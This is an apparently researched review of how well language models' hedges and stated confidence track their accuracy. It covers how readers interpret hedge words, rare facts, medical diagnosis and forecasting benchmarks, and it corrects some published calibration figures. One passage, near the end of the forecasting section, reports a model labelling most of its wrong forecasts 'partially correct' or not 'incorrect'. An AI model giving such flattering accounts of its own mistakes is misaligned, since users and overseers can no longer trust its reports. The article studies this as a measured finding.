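A model may hedge differently depending on whom it seems to be talking to. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 250 trivia questions and gave them roles to play: an employee answering the boss, a suspect under interrogation, a citizen speaking to a monarch. The instructions allowed the models to express their confidence as a percentage, in words or not at all. Most models used one form or none in a neutral setting, but when answering the same questions for a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers.

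To see whether the words matched the facts, they compared strengtheners such as "definitely" with weakeners such as "perhaps", using a measure called Yule's Y:

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc))

Here a and b are the numbers of right and wrong answers with a strengthener, and c and d are the same counts for answers with a weakener. If a model strengthens 40 right and 10 wrong answers and weakens 20 right and 30 wrong ones, Y is 0.42. A value of 0 means no relationship, and a negative value means that weakeners tend to accompany right answers. The results ranged from a perfect match to a negative relationship, depending on the model and the role. They also varied widely between academic subjects in a second experiment. The models' stated percentages were no more consistent, with calibration errors of up to 44 points.

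However, a model can easily get an extreme value of Y. If its only weakener is on a wrong answer, it scores a perfect 1, no matter how many other wrong answers it strengthens. The list of strengtheners also includes "likely" and "I believe", which other researchers treat as mild hedges. The experiment is good evidence that hedging changes with context, but weaker evidence of how well any one model hedges.

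A phrase could still be useful, whatever people take it to mean, if a model always attached it to answers with the same success rate. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* with seven models and seven sets of questions. For each phrase, they measured the share of right answers on one part of a set and used that share as the phrase's confidence on the rest. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08, compared with 0.17 for the percentages the models stated. But when they applied the same values to a different set of questions, the error rose to 0.18. Answers with a phrase such as "fairly certain" were right more often on sets where the model did well overall. The order of the phrases by accuracy also changed from set to set, with an average rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time.

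Liu and Cohan ranked phrases by the model's internal confidence instead of its accuracy and found a much more consistent order, with a correlation of 0.68 or more for most of their 13 models, including GPT-5. Much of this consistency came from counting the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. Without that category, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The phrases also differed little in internal confidence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation between phrases was only about 8% of the mean. A reader therefore learns more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it uses.

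A model's "probably" conveys different levels of confidence in different subjects, so experience with it in one field is a poor guide in the next. This makes it harder to interpret than a person's. According to the linguistic research that Ulmer and colleagues review, individuals usually use such words consistently, so one can learn that a particular colleague's "probably" means almost certain.

### What readers take from a hedge

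Even if a model used its hedging words with perfect consistency, readers would interpret them differently. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2022) reviews research on how people interpret probability phrases. In one common method, people judge how well each value from 0% to 100% fits a word such as "likely", which produces a curve that is usually broad. For some physicians, the values that fit "possible" span 63 percentage points. The curves also differ from person to person, among experts as well as lay people, and even "certain" and "impossible" do not mean the same to everyone.

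Hedging words have broad meanings partly because people use few of them, on average no more than ten, so each has to cover a good part of the probability scale. Another reason is that readers adjust the meaning to the subject, so the same phrase suggests a higher probability for a common event than for a rare one.

Unlike numbers, words also draw attention to either the chance that something is true or the chance that it isn't. "There is a small probability that the road is closed" and "It is unlikely that the road is closed" can stand for the same percentage, but the first makes people think of a closed road and the second of an open one, which can affect what they decide to do. A model that swaps one phrase for the other may change the advice without changing its stated confidence.

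People also hedge out of politeness. Someone who says "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" may have no doubt about it. Hedging also protects the speaker, since a forecaster who said "likely" can keep some credibility if the event doesn't happen. Listeners take these motives into account. In one of the experiments that Ulmer and colleagues review, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. They presumably heard the word as a gentle way to break bad news. Readers who interpret a chatbot's hedges the same way may mistake a real warning of uncertainty for politeness.

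Readers also can't assume that models hedge for the same reasons people do. People hedge more when the consequences are serious. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models communicate risk, cites work by Jackson and colleagues in which models explained probabilities less often when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

When people see only words, they tend to read high probabilities as lower than the writer meant and low ones as higher. In one study of drug side effects, people who saw only words overestimated a chance of 2 in 100 and underestimated one of 85 in 100, compared with people who also saw the number. So hedges work worst near the ends of the scale, where users most need to know that an answer is almost certainly right or wrong.

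Readers often misinterpret uncertainty terms even when each term has a defined meaning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assigns a range of probabilities to each of its terms, but readers' interpretations agreed with those ranges only 28% of the time. Printing the numbers in brackets after the words raised agreement to 54%. Dhami and Mandel also write that most people prefer to give their own uncertainty in words but receive other people's in numbers.

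The confidence readers take from hedges also varies by language. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to rate the confidence conveyed by answers that GPT-5 mini had hedged in their language. The average range was 39% to 61% in English, 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest phrases, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest. The study had ten or fewer people per language and used different phrases in each, so it cannot separate differences between readers from differences between phrases. In either case, a scale built for English would be inaccurate for answers in Italian.

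### Do models and people read the same phrases alike?

Researchers usually have a model judge how decisive an answer sounds, so many results on faithfulness depend on whether the model's scores match people's readings. Yona and colleagues compared the scores of their judge, Gemini Ultra, with survey data on 18 phrases and found general agreement. *MetaFaith* found a correlation of only 0.21 between the same method's scores and people's average ratings of 300 hedged answers. A revised version of the method reached 0.67. Tao and colleagues tried Yona and colleagues' 2024 method with GPT-5 as the judge, and its scores were typically 17 points away from the human average. Simply asking GPT-5 for a number reduced the gap to 14 points.

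Models therefore interpret hedges roughly as people do, but with errors large enough that they can confuse phrases expressing similar levels of confidence. This makes the exact scores less reliable for models that hedge when instructed to. It has little effect on the finding that the older models sounded certain when they were not, because their answers contained no hedges for a judge to misread.

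### A well-matched hedge that readers still misread

Tao and colleagues print a few sentences from their collection together with the five ratings that each received:

| Wording of the answer | Lowest rating | Highest rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm positive that…" | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| Plain statement | 70 | 85 | 78 |
| "The general consensus is that…" | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| "I would say…" | 55 | 70 | 62 |
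| "If I recall correctly, it might have been…" | 45 | 65 | 55 |
| "I cannot confirm…" | 25 | 45 | 35 |

Suppose a model begins 100 answers with "If I recall correctly, it might have been", and 55 of them are right. That matches the five raters' average rating of 55%, so by the usual measure the model's calibration error is zero. Now suppose each rater treats their own rating as the chance that an answer is right, and checks the answer only if that chance is below 60%. The three who gave 45, 50 and 55 check every answer. The two who gave 60 and 65 accept all 100, including the 45 wrong ones, even though the calibration error is zero. They would have checked the answers if they had known that only 55% were right.

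Screening had already removed most disagreement from these ratings, so ordinary readers will differ more. The range for "possible", 17% to 89%, shows how much more. Ulmer and colleagues report an average reading of 42%. If a model used the word only for answers that are right 42% of the time, a reader at the top of that range would overestimate their accuracy by 47 percentage points, and a reader at the bottom would underestimate it by 25.

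Raters gave the plain statement in the table an average of 78, below "I'm positive", so they did not treat the absence of a hedge as certainty. But 78 would still be too high for the models that Sadi and colleagues tested, whose unhedged answers were right 60% of the time. The models' hedged answers were right 36% of the time, about the rating given to "I cannot confirm" and well below the 55 given to "it might have been". The comparison is rough because each sentence got only five ratings and the models answered different questions, half of them deliberately incomplete. Still, it suggests that readers can take too much confidence from a model's answers even when they notice the hedges and discount the plain statements.

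## Are models overconfident on subjects they know little about?

Models answer more accurately about subjects that came up often in their training data. The claim about unfamiliar subjects is that, as a subject becomes rarer in the training data, accuracy falls faster than stated confidence, so the gap between the two grows. This can be true even if confidence also falls. For example, if accuracy drops from 80% to 30% and stated confidence drops from 85% to 60%, overconfidence rises from 5 points to 30.

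Outsiders cannot count how often a fact occurs in a commercial model's training data, so researchers use substitutes such as Wikipedia page views. They also define "unfamiliar" in different ways. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) distinguish languages, cultures, specialist fields and periods on which training data are thin. For calibration, it helps to separate rare facts (the birthplace of a little-known athlete) from specialist fields (the diagnosis of rare diseases), and both from questions with missing information. A model may be unable to answer an incomplete question even when its training data cover the subject well.

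### Rare facts

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions in PopQA by how many people view the Wikipedia page of each question's target, then compared the most viewed third with the least viewed third. Models that declined a question still had to give a best guess with a confidence, so the table covers every question.

| | Accuracy, common facts | Accuracy, rare facts | ECE, common facts | ECE, rare facts |
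|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.7% | 30.1% | 0.073 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.0% | 21.3% | 0.264 | 0.479 |

Both models were much less well calibrated on rare facts, but GPT-5 mini was far better calibrated than the older GPT-4o mini. Each was right on about 35% of the rare questions it chose to answer, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.222 for GPT-5 mini and 0.575 for GPT-4o mini. If all of that error was overconfidence, average stated confidence was about 57% for GPT-5 mini and 92% for GPT-4o mini.

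Confidence can also stay almost the same when accuracy falls sharply. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, by having them recommend items from catalogues and state their confidence in each. A recommendation counted as correct if the item existed in the catalogue. Between 97% and 99% of the recommended films did, but only 39% to 51% of the toys, most of which are obscure products. Average confidence ranged from 67% to 86%, and each model's stayed roughly the same across catalogues, at about 73% for Claude and 85% for Mistral Large.

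As a result, all four models were overconfident about toys, by 24 to 43 points, and underconfident about films. Ravikumar attributes this partly to the request, which asked for confidence in general terms. The models may have rated how good a recommendation was instead of how likely the product was to exist.

### Better judgement with more overconfidence

An older experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) compared questions about who a celebrity's mother or father is with questions that name the parent and ask for the child. The facts needed to answer the second kind are rarer in training data. Two versions of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-Instruct, answered 1,513 questions of each kind and labeled each answer "certain" or "uncertain".

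The researchers measured how often right answers were labelled "certain" and wrong ones "uncertain". The labels were correct more often on the rarer questions, at 72% compared with 64% for GPT-Instruct and 68% compared with 62% for ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that models judge the limits of their knowledge better on less common questions. The last two columns of the table were calculated from their published figures.

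| | Accuracy | Answers marked "certain" | Errors among "certain" answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Instruct, asked for a parent | 55% | 64% | 35% | 0.63 |
| GPT-Instruct, asked for a child | 15% | 40% | 65% | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT, asked for a parent | 58% | 77% | 37% | 0.58 |
| ChatGPT, asked for a child | 13% | 44% | 71% | 0.79 |

The AUROC figures support the conclusion, since "certain" separated right answers from wrong ones much better on the rarer questions, which were about children. ChatGPT used the word for 68% of its wrong answers about parents but only 36% of its wrong answers about children. It was still more overconfident about children, because its accuracy was 45 points lower than on parents while its use of "certain" was only 33 points lower. Its "certain" answers were wrong 37% of the time about parents and 71% of the time about children.

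Discrimination therefore improved while calibration got worse. The share of fitting labels hides this because, when nearly every answer is wrong, a model can score well by marking them all "uncertain". If ChatGPT had done this for its answers about children, 87% of its labels would have fitted. Ni and colleagues also report that ChatGPT's word probabilities did much better than its words, with 88% fitting, but that is barely better than always saying "uncertain", and it required tuning a threshold on similar questions.

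The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of a fact's rarity from the effect of the direction in which it is asked. Text about celebrities usually names the celebrity first and then the parent, so a model asked for the child has to reverse the fact. Both models are several generations old, and neither they nor the questions are a good basis for estimating how often current models make such errors.

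### A familiar name without the fact

ChatGPT's wrong answers about the parents of celebrities sounded certain twice as often as its wrong answers about the children of obscure people. The familiarity of the celebrities' names may explain this. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured fame by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on the person or place, and association by the number of articles that mention both the question's subject and the answer. They measured confidence by the average probability of the words in the answer.

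On films and songs, models were more confident in a wrong answer if it often appeared in the same articles as the question's subject. For ChatGPT, the rank correlation between confidence and appearing together was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, after allowing for the fame of both the subject and the answer. For example, a model asked for a film's director may name its producer, because the producer's name often appears with the film's.

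Basketball players and their birthplaces seldom appear in the same article, and the player's fame mattered more in questions about where players were born. All three models tested on these questions gave higher probability to wrong birthplaces when the player was better known, although the correlations were only about 0.16. ChatGPT's wrong answers were mostly the same few famous cities. The median wrong answer had a page in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the true birthplace.

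The idea that models favour famous names fits films less well. When ChatGPT named the wrong director, the median one had a page in five languages, compared with 21 for the right director. The results are also correlations, and they come from GPT-3.5 and open models of up to 32 billion parameters.

The two studies are compatible if familiar names make models more confident, even when they can't recall the requested fact. An obscure name would then make "uncertain" a more likely answer, but a famous name would not, even if the requested fact is obscure. Models could therefore judge their limits better on obscure people than on famous ones and still be badly overconfident about both. Neither study tests this explanation directly, and one measured words while the other measured probabilities.

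Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, provide experimental evidence that models make more errors when the wrong options are famous names. They changed only the wrong options in 874 multiple-choice questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose correctly 67% of the time when the wrong options were less famous than the right one, and 59% when they were more famous. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 65% to 55%.

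In 22 smaller open models, accuracy was 45% when the models chose an obscure option and 3% when they chose a famous one. The average probability of the chosen option stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however famous the option was, so the models' confidence did not reflect the drop in accuracy. Much of that drop is built into the test, because several versions of each question make every famous option wrong.

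### Errors a model makes every time

Asking a question several times does not expose a mistake that the model makes every time. When a model makes such a mistake, the right answer may not even be among its likeliest alternatives. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers that small open models gave with a probability of at least 95%. On rare facts, the first word of the true answer had a median rank of 42 for Mistral-7B, and in over a third of cases it was not among the 100 likeliest words. On common facts, it was usually near the top.

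Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested whether training can teach models to recognise their own errors. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, how much probability they would give to the correct option. They read these predictions from the model's internal state with a simple linear formula, not from its words.

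Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy on topics kept out of training (0.04). After training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73. That is a large improvement, but the comparison is partly between confidence stated in words and an internal signal.

The researchers then compared the predictions with the consistency of the model's answers:

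consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ p log p

Here M is the number of options and p is the probability of each. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if another is.

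On science and medicine, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, their correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The predictions were good when the model reliably chose the right option, but far too high when it reliably chose the same wrong one. They never fell below 25%, the chance of guessing correctly at random, although the model did worse than that on many questions.

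The pattern was reversed on arithmetic. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy, because the test problems closely resembled the training problems. When the researchers gave models trained on arithmetic questions about science or medicine, the predictions again followed consistency. Across all the tests, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more the prediction followed consistency.

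On questions unlike those it trained on, the model has learned to predict how firmly it will settle on an answer. It settles on a repeated error as firmly as on a fact, so it predicts success in both cases and the error goes undetected. Yax and colleagues suggest that the model has no other general signal of whether it will succeed, because a false belief picked up in training can be internally indistinguishable from a true one. On familiar types of question, it can also use its record of past successes and failures.

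"Training data" in this experiment means the questions used to teach self-assessment, not the text from which the models first learned their facts. The results therefore do not directly show that confidence is less reliable on subjects that are rare in that text. The experiment used small models that answered without reasoning, so larger models may do better. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found a similar limit in three models that also process images, the largest with 31 billion parameters. Training on their own results taught them roughly how accurate they were overall, but not which new kinds of task they would do poorly on.

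### Specialist fields

Diagnosing a rare disease takes more than the recall needed to name an athlete's birthplace, because the model must also reason from the patient's symptoms. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, gave models the clinical findings of real patients and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses with a confidence for each. Eight small open models put the right disease first in about 40% of cases when it affected at least one person in 100,000. For rarer diseases, the best of them did so in only 4.6% of cases, and the models' stated confidence stayed far too high.

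How well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones ranged from little better than chance to an AUROC of 0.90. But even a perfect ranking would have been of limited use. If a model is right in 4.6% of cases and a doctor accepts its answers in 10%, at most 46% of the accepted answers (4.6/10) can be right.

Larger models are more accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right about 19% of the time on the rarest diseases, or 22% with reasoning, which removes the limit at that level of acceptance. A disease can be rare among patients but not in medical texts. Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that texts mention equally often and found much the same gap in accuracy, but they had too few pairs to rule out an effect of training data.

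Some current models hardly vary the confidence they state in their diagnoses. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.5-27B, and the models rated their confidence in nearly all leading diagnoses at 4 or 5 out of 5, whatever their internal certainty.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, on 37 programming languages and reported more overconfidence in rare ones such as COBOL and Prolog than in Python or JavaScript. The evidence is less clear than that conclusion, because one of the study's own analyses, which defines overestimation differently, found more of it in languages where the models did well.

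The newest models are much more likely to say when they do not know an answer. On AA-Omniscience, a test of hard specialist questions, models can decline to answer, and the hallucination rate measures how often they guess wrongly instead. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 28%, when the test came out. GPT-5's rate was more than three times as high. In Artificial Analysis's latest results, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon are at 4%, although the test has changed somewhat since its release.

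A low rate shows that a model declines to answer when it should, but it doesn't show that the model's stated confidence is calibrated. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly.

### Questions with information missing

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one experiment, they added warnings that details might be incomplete. In the other, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They did not remove any facts about patients in either experiment, although their title refers to missing clinical information.

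| | Average confidence, all options present | Average confidence, correct option removed | Chose "insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 69.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 86.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 87.1% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.8% | 97.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.7% | 99.8% | 23.8% |

GPT-5's confidence fell by 12 points, but the two small open models became more confident. The share of replies that were wrong but had a confidence of at least 80% rose from 3% to 19% for GPT-5 and from 18% to 43% for GPT-4o. The models failed to detect that something was wrong with most of these questions.

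It is less clear that the models failed to notice missing information. The question still contained everything needed to work out the answer, but the answer was no longer among the options. A model that knew the answer had no accurate option to choose, since "none of the above" was not available. The averages in the table also include confidence in the choice of "insufficient information", so a high average is not always a fault.

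Even the strongest warning lowered average confidence by only one to four points. Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but the questions were complete and accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5's confidence was already slightly below its accuracy, so it would have been less well calibrated if the warnings had lowered its confidence much more.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 nano on 45 invented cases in which it had to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems caused by depression. Some cases left out patient information, such as cognitive test results or a relative's account. In the cases that had a correct answer, average confidence was 84% when the evidence was clear and 73% when information was missing, while accuracy was 100% and 94%. Confidence fell more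 than accuracy, which is the opposite of the usual claim. The model was underconfident in both conditions, as strong models were on the unknowable questions in ConfidenceBench.

This was a small pilot with one small model, but *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) found a similar result. Its system matches patients to medical trials and gives a confidence score meant to show whether the patient's record contains enough information. Removing facts critical to the match lowered the score more than removing irrelevant ones. Both systems were instructed to consider whether they had enough information. The open models that Sadi and colleagues tested had no such instruction, and they hedged their wrong answers barely more often when a question left out its subject.

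Nazzal found overconfidence where the evidence conflicted. On cases with moderate evidence of Alzheimer-type decline but also signs of depression, GPT-4.1 nano was right in four of nine attempts, but its confidence averaged 73%. The nine attempts covered only three cases, each worded in three ways.

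## Are models overconfident about recent and coming events?

A language model's training data end at its training cutoff date, so the model has little or no information about later events. The problem this causes depends on the question. If a user asks about an event after the cutoff, such as last month's election, a model without search can't look up the result. If the user asks about next month's election, nobody knows the result yet. If the user asks about current news and the model can search for it, the answer depends on what the search returns and on whether the model accounts for its training data being out of date.

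A model without web search has to forecast any event after its training cutoff, even one that has already happened, such as last month's election. Researchers use such events to test forecasting because they can score the answers immediately. However, in these tests they tell the model that it is making a forecast. A user who asks who the prime minister is gives no such hint, and the model may name the previous one without expressing doubt. A model can therefore be well calibrated when it forecasts and still present outdated facts as current.

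### KalshiBench and its calibration figures

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, which takes its questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on future events. Nel gave five models 300 yes-or-no questions, mostly about sport, politics and entertainment. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the cutoff date he used for all five models. The models saw each question and the rules for settling it, but no news.

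The models' accuracy ranged from 64.3% to 69.3%. Their published ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident, that four of them forecast worse than someone who always states the overall share of "yes" outcomes, and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

One published figure looks odd. GPT-5.2 was supposedly right only 34% of the time when it stated 90% or more, although it was right 65% of the time overall. The wording of the prompt probably explains this. GPT-5.2 had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was "yes", so if it was 90% sure of "no", it should have written 10. It answered "no" 231 times but gave only one number below 50, so it was evidently stating its confidence in its own answer instead.

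Nel's calibration table takes these numbers literally, as the chance of "yes". Its "accuracy" column is actually the share of events that resolved "yes". For GPT-5.2, the column adds up to 121 events across all confidence levels, which is exactly how many of the 300 resolved "yes". The model gave 196 correct answers. Since its average confidence was above the "yes" share at every level, the ECE is simply the difference between the two overall averages:

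ECE = 0.798 − 0.403 = 0.395

This compares GPT-5.2's confidence in its answers with how often the events happened, but the two are unrelated when most of the answers are "no".

Another of Nel's tables allows the right comparison because it treats an answer of 10 as 90% confidence in "no". On that basis, GPT-5.2's average confidence was 80.1%, and 28% of its answers above 90% confidence were wrong. The calibration table implies 66%. The last column below subtracts each model's accuracy from its average confidence.

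| | Published ECE | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 191 | 177 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 204 | 42 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 211 | 70 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 231 | 1 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 228 | 117 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 points |

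Claude mostly followed the instruction, so its ECE is roughly correct, but it isn't comparable with GPT-5.2's. The other three models seem to have given the probability of "yes" on some questions and the probability that their own answer was correct on others. Much of the threefold difference in published ECE therefore comes from how each model interpreted the instruction.

Overconfidence remains after the correction, at about 15 points for GPT-5.2. With 300 questions, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about five points either way. Claude's average overconfidence could therefore be due to chance, but the other models' is too large. All five models were too sure of their most confident answers. Of the answers given with more than 90% confidence, between 15% (DeepSeek) and 32% (Qwen) were wrong. Claude gave 36 events less than a 10% chance, 5% on average, and seven of them happened.

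The published Brier scores contain the same mistake. GPT-5.2's is 0.433, but an estimate from the spread of its numbers and its average confidence when wrong gives about 0.25. That is still no better than stating 40% for every question, which would have scored 0.24. DeepSeek's score falls from 0.339 to about 0.22, so Claude was not the only model to beat this constant forecast.

The claim that reasoning worsens calibration relied mainly on GPT-5.2's ECE, and it does not follow from the corrected figures. The three models that Nel describes as using extended reasoning are still the most overconfident, but they come from different companies and differ in many other ways. Nel did not test any model both with and without extended reasoning. ConfidenceBench did vary GPT-5's reasoning effort, and the model's calibration was no worse at the higher settings.

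### Before and after the training cutoff

KalshiBench covers only events after the cutoff, so it cannot show whether models are more overconfident about those than about earlier ones. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared the two using 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, another exchange for bets on events. About half had resolved by the end of 2024 and the rest after late June 2025. Four Claude models and two older Qwen models gave probabilities from the question alone.

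The Claude models did slightly worse on the earlier questions than on the later ones. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were between 0.196 and 0.220 on the earlier questions and between 0.183 and 0.192 on the later ones. If the models had memorized the outcomes of the earlier events, they should have done much better on those questions.

The Qwen models are a useful comparison because their training data end in October 2023 and, according to the study, include neither group of events. Their scores also improved on the later questions, by 0.021 and 0.030, compared with 0.010 to 0.031 for the Claude models. The later questions were probably easier, and passing the cutoff had no visible effect on the score.

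Li and colleagues also split Claude Opus's Brier score into its parts. Miscalibration, the average squared gap between stated probability and actual frequency, fell from 0.023 on the earlier events to 0.012 on the later ones, so the typical gap fell from about 15 percentage points to 11. Discrimination also fell, from 0.048 to 0.034. Opus was therefore worse at telling which unseen events would happen, but its probabilities were at least as close to the actual frequencies. The uncertainty ranges for the two miscalibration figures overlap, so the apparent improvement may be due to chance.

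A model can stay reasonably calibrated by keeping its forecasts closer to the overall share of events that happen, but such cautious forecasts provide little information. Li and colleagues suggest that the models did this, because the Claude models' errors were more alike on the later questions (an average correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.53 before). On the later questions, the Claude models beat a constant forecast by only 0.024 to 0.033.

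The division between the two periods does not match every model's cutoff. Li and colleagues give Claude Sonnet 4.6 a cutoff of January 2026, and their counts imply that 488 of its 1,152 later questions had resolved before then. The same problem affects only 51 questions for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.1.

The study also groups together all events after the cutoff, whether they happened weeks or months later. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of analyses by the forecasting website Metaculus and of outside research, cites the Daily Oracle test, in which models' performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Giving the models retrieved articles reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. If the models' confidence stayed the same, they would have become more overconfident, but the figure measures only how well they predicted.

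### Forecasts made with current news

People who use models for forecasting usually give them recent news. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models this way on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. Each model received summaries of relevant articles and made five forecasts per question, which Lu combined.

The models were fairly well calibrated on events they gave less than a 10% chance, but typically overconfident about events they rated as likely. GPT-4.1's probabilities were close to the actual frequencies up to about 70%. Above that, far fewer events happened than it predicted. Qwen3-32B gave probabilities close to 100% to events that happened only half the time.

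Whether the models' estimates were too high or too low depended on the prompt. Lu also asked the models to write a scene, set on the day the question was resolved, in which two well-known forecasters discuss the outcome. In that format, both Claude Sonnet models gave about a 50% chance to events that happened 80% of the time.

Lu concludes that expert forecasters were far better than the models, with a Brier score of 0.0225 compared with 0.135 for OpenAI's o3, the best model. But the experts' figure is a median over questions, while o3's is an average. The experts' median equals the score for giving 85% to a single event that happens. A few bad misses hardly affect a median but raise an average considerably. The experts' average was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's. On a smaller set of questions, the experts averaged 0.122 and the best model 0.131. The experts answered only some of the questions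 in each set, so neither comparison shows who forecast better.

Newer models have sometimes been underconfident instead. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok predict all 104 matches of the tournament about a day before kick-off, using web search. Each model gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw. The outcome a model considered most likely happened more often than the model predicted, by an average of about 7 percentage points for Gemini and 12 for Claude.

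This is weak evidence that current models are underconfident in general. Favourites did unusually well in this tournament. Teams with about a 62% chance of winning according to the betting odds won 78% of the time, so anyone who had trusted the odds would have looked underconfident. The four models' probabilities followed the odds almost exactly, and the models agreed on the most likely outcome in 92% of matches, so the results are little more than one test of the betting market. With 104 matches, chance alone could shift the share of correct picks by about nine points.

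Ding and colleagues also gave the models each final score and asked them to assess their own forecasts. Gemini labelled 86% of its wrong picks "incorrect", while ChatGPT labelled only 36% of its wrong picks "incorrect" and another 55% "partially correct". A model's account of its past mistakes can therefore be misleading even when its probabilities were reasonable.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent overconfidence or underconfidence when it averaged the football forecasts of seven model versions. Averaging can hide the errors of individual models, since an overconfident model may offset an underconfident one. The models also separately rated their overall confidence. Their most likely outcome was correct 49.8% of the time in the lowest-confidence group of forecasts and 73.1% of the time in the highest. The ratings helped to identify the better forecasts, although they were not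 calibrated probabilities of being right.

### What the forecasting tournaments add

The longest record of live forecasts comes from Metaculus, which since 2024 has compared a team of leading AI forecasting programs (bots) with a team of ten professional forecasters. Both teams answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. On the scale below, zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

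| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest result, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026), is that the professionals' lead over the bots was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually. ForecastBench, a separate comparison, reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. But its human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

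These results measure the overall quality of the forecasts and don't separate out calibration. They are still evidence about overconfidence, because the tournaments' scoring penalizes it heavily. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a single very confident mistake can erase a season's gains, while an extreme forecast that turns out right adds only a limited amount to the score. A team of bots that was often nearly certain and wrong could hardly have kept up with the professionals.

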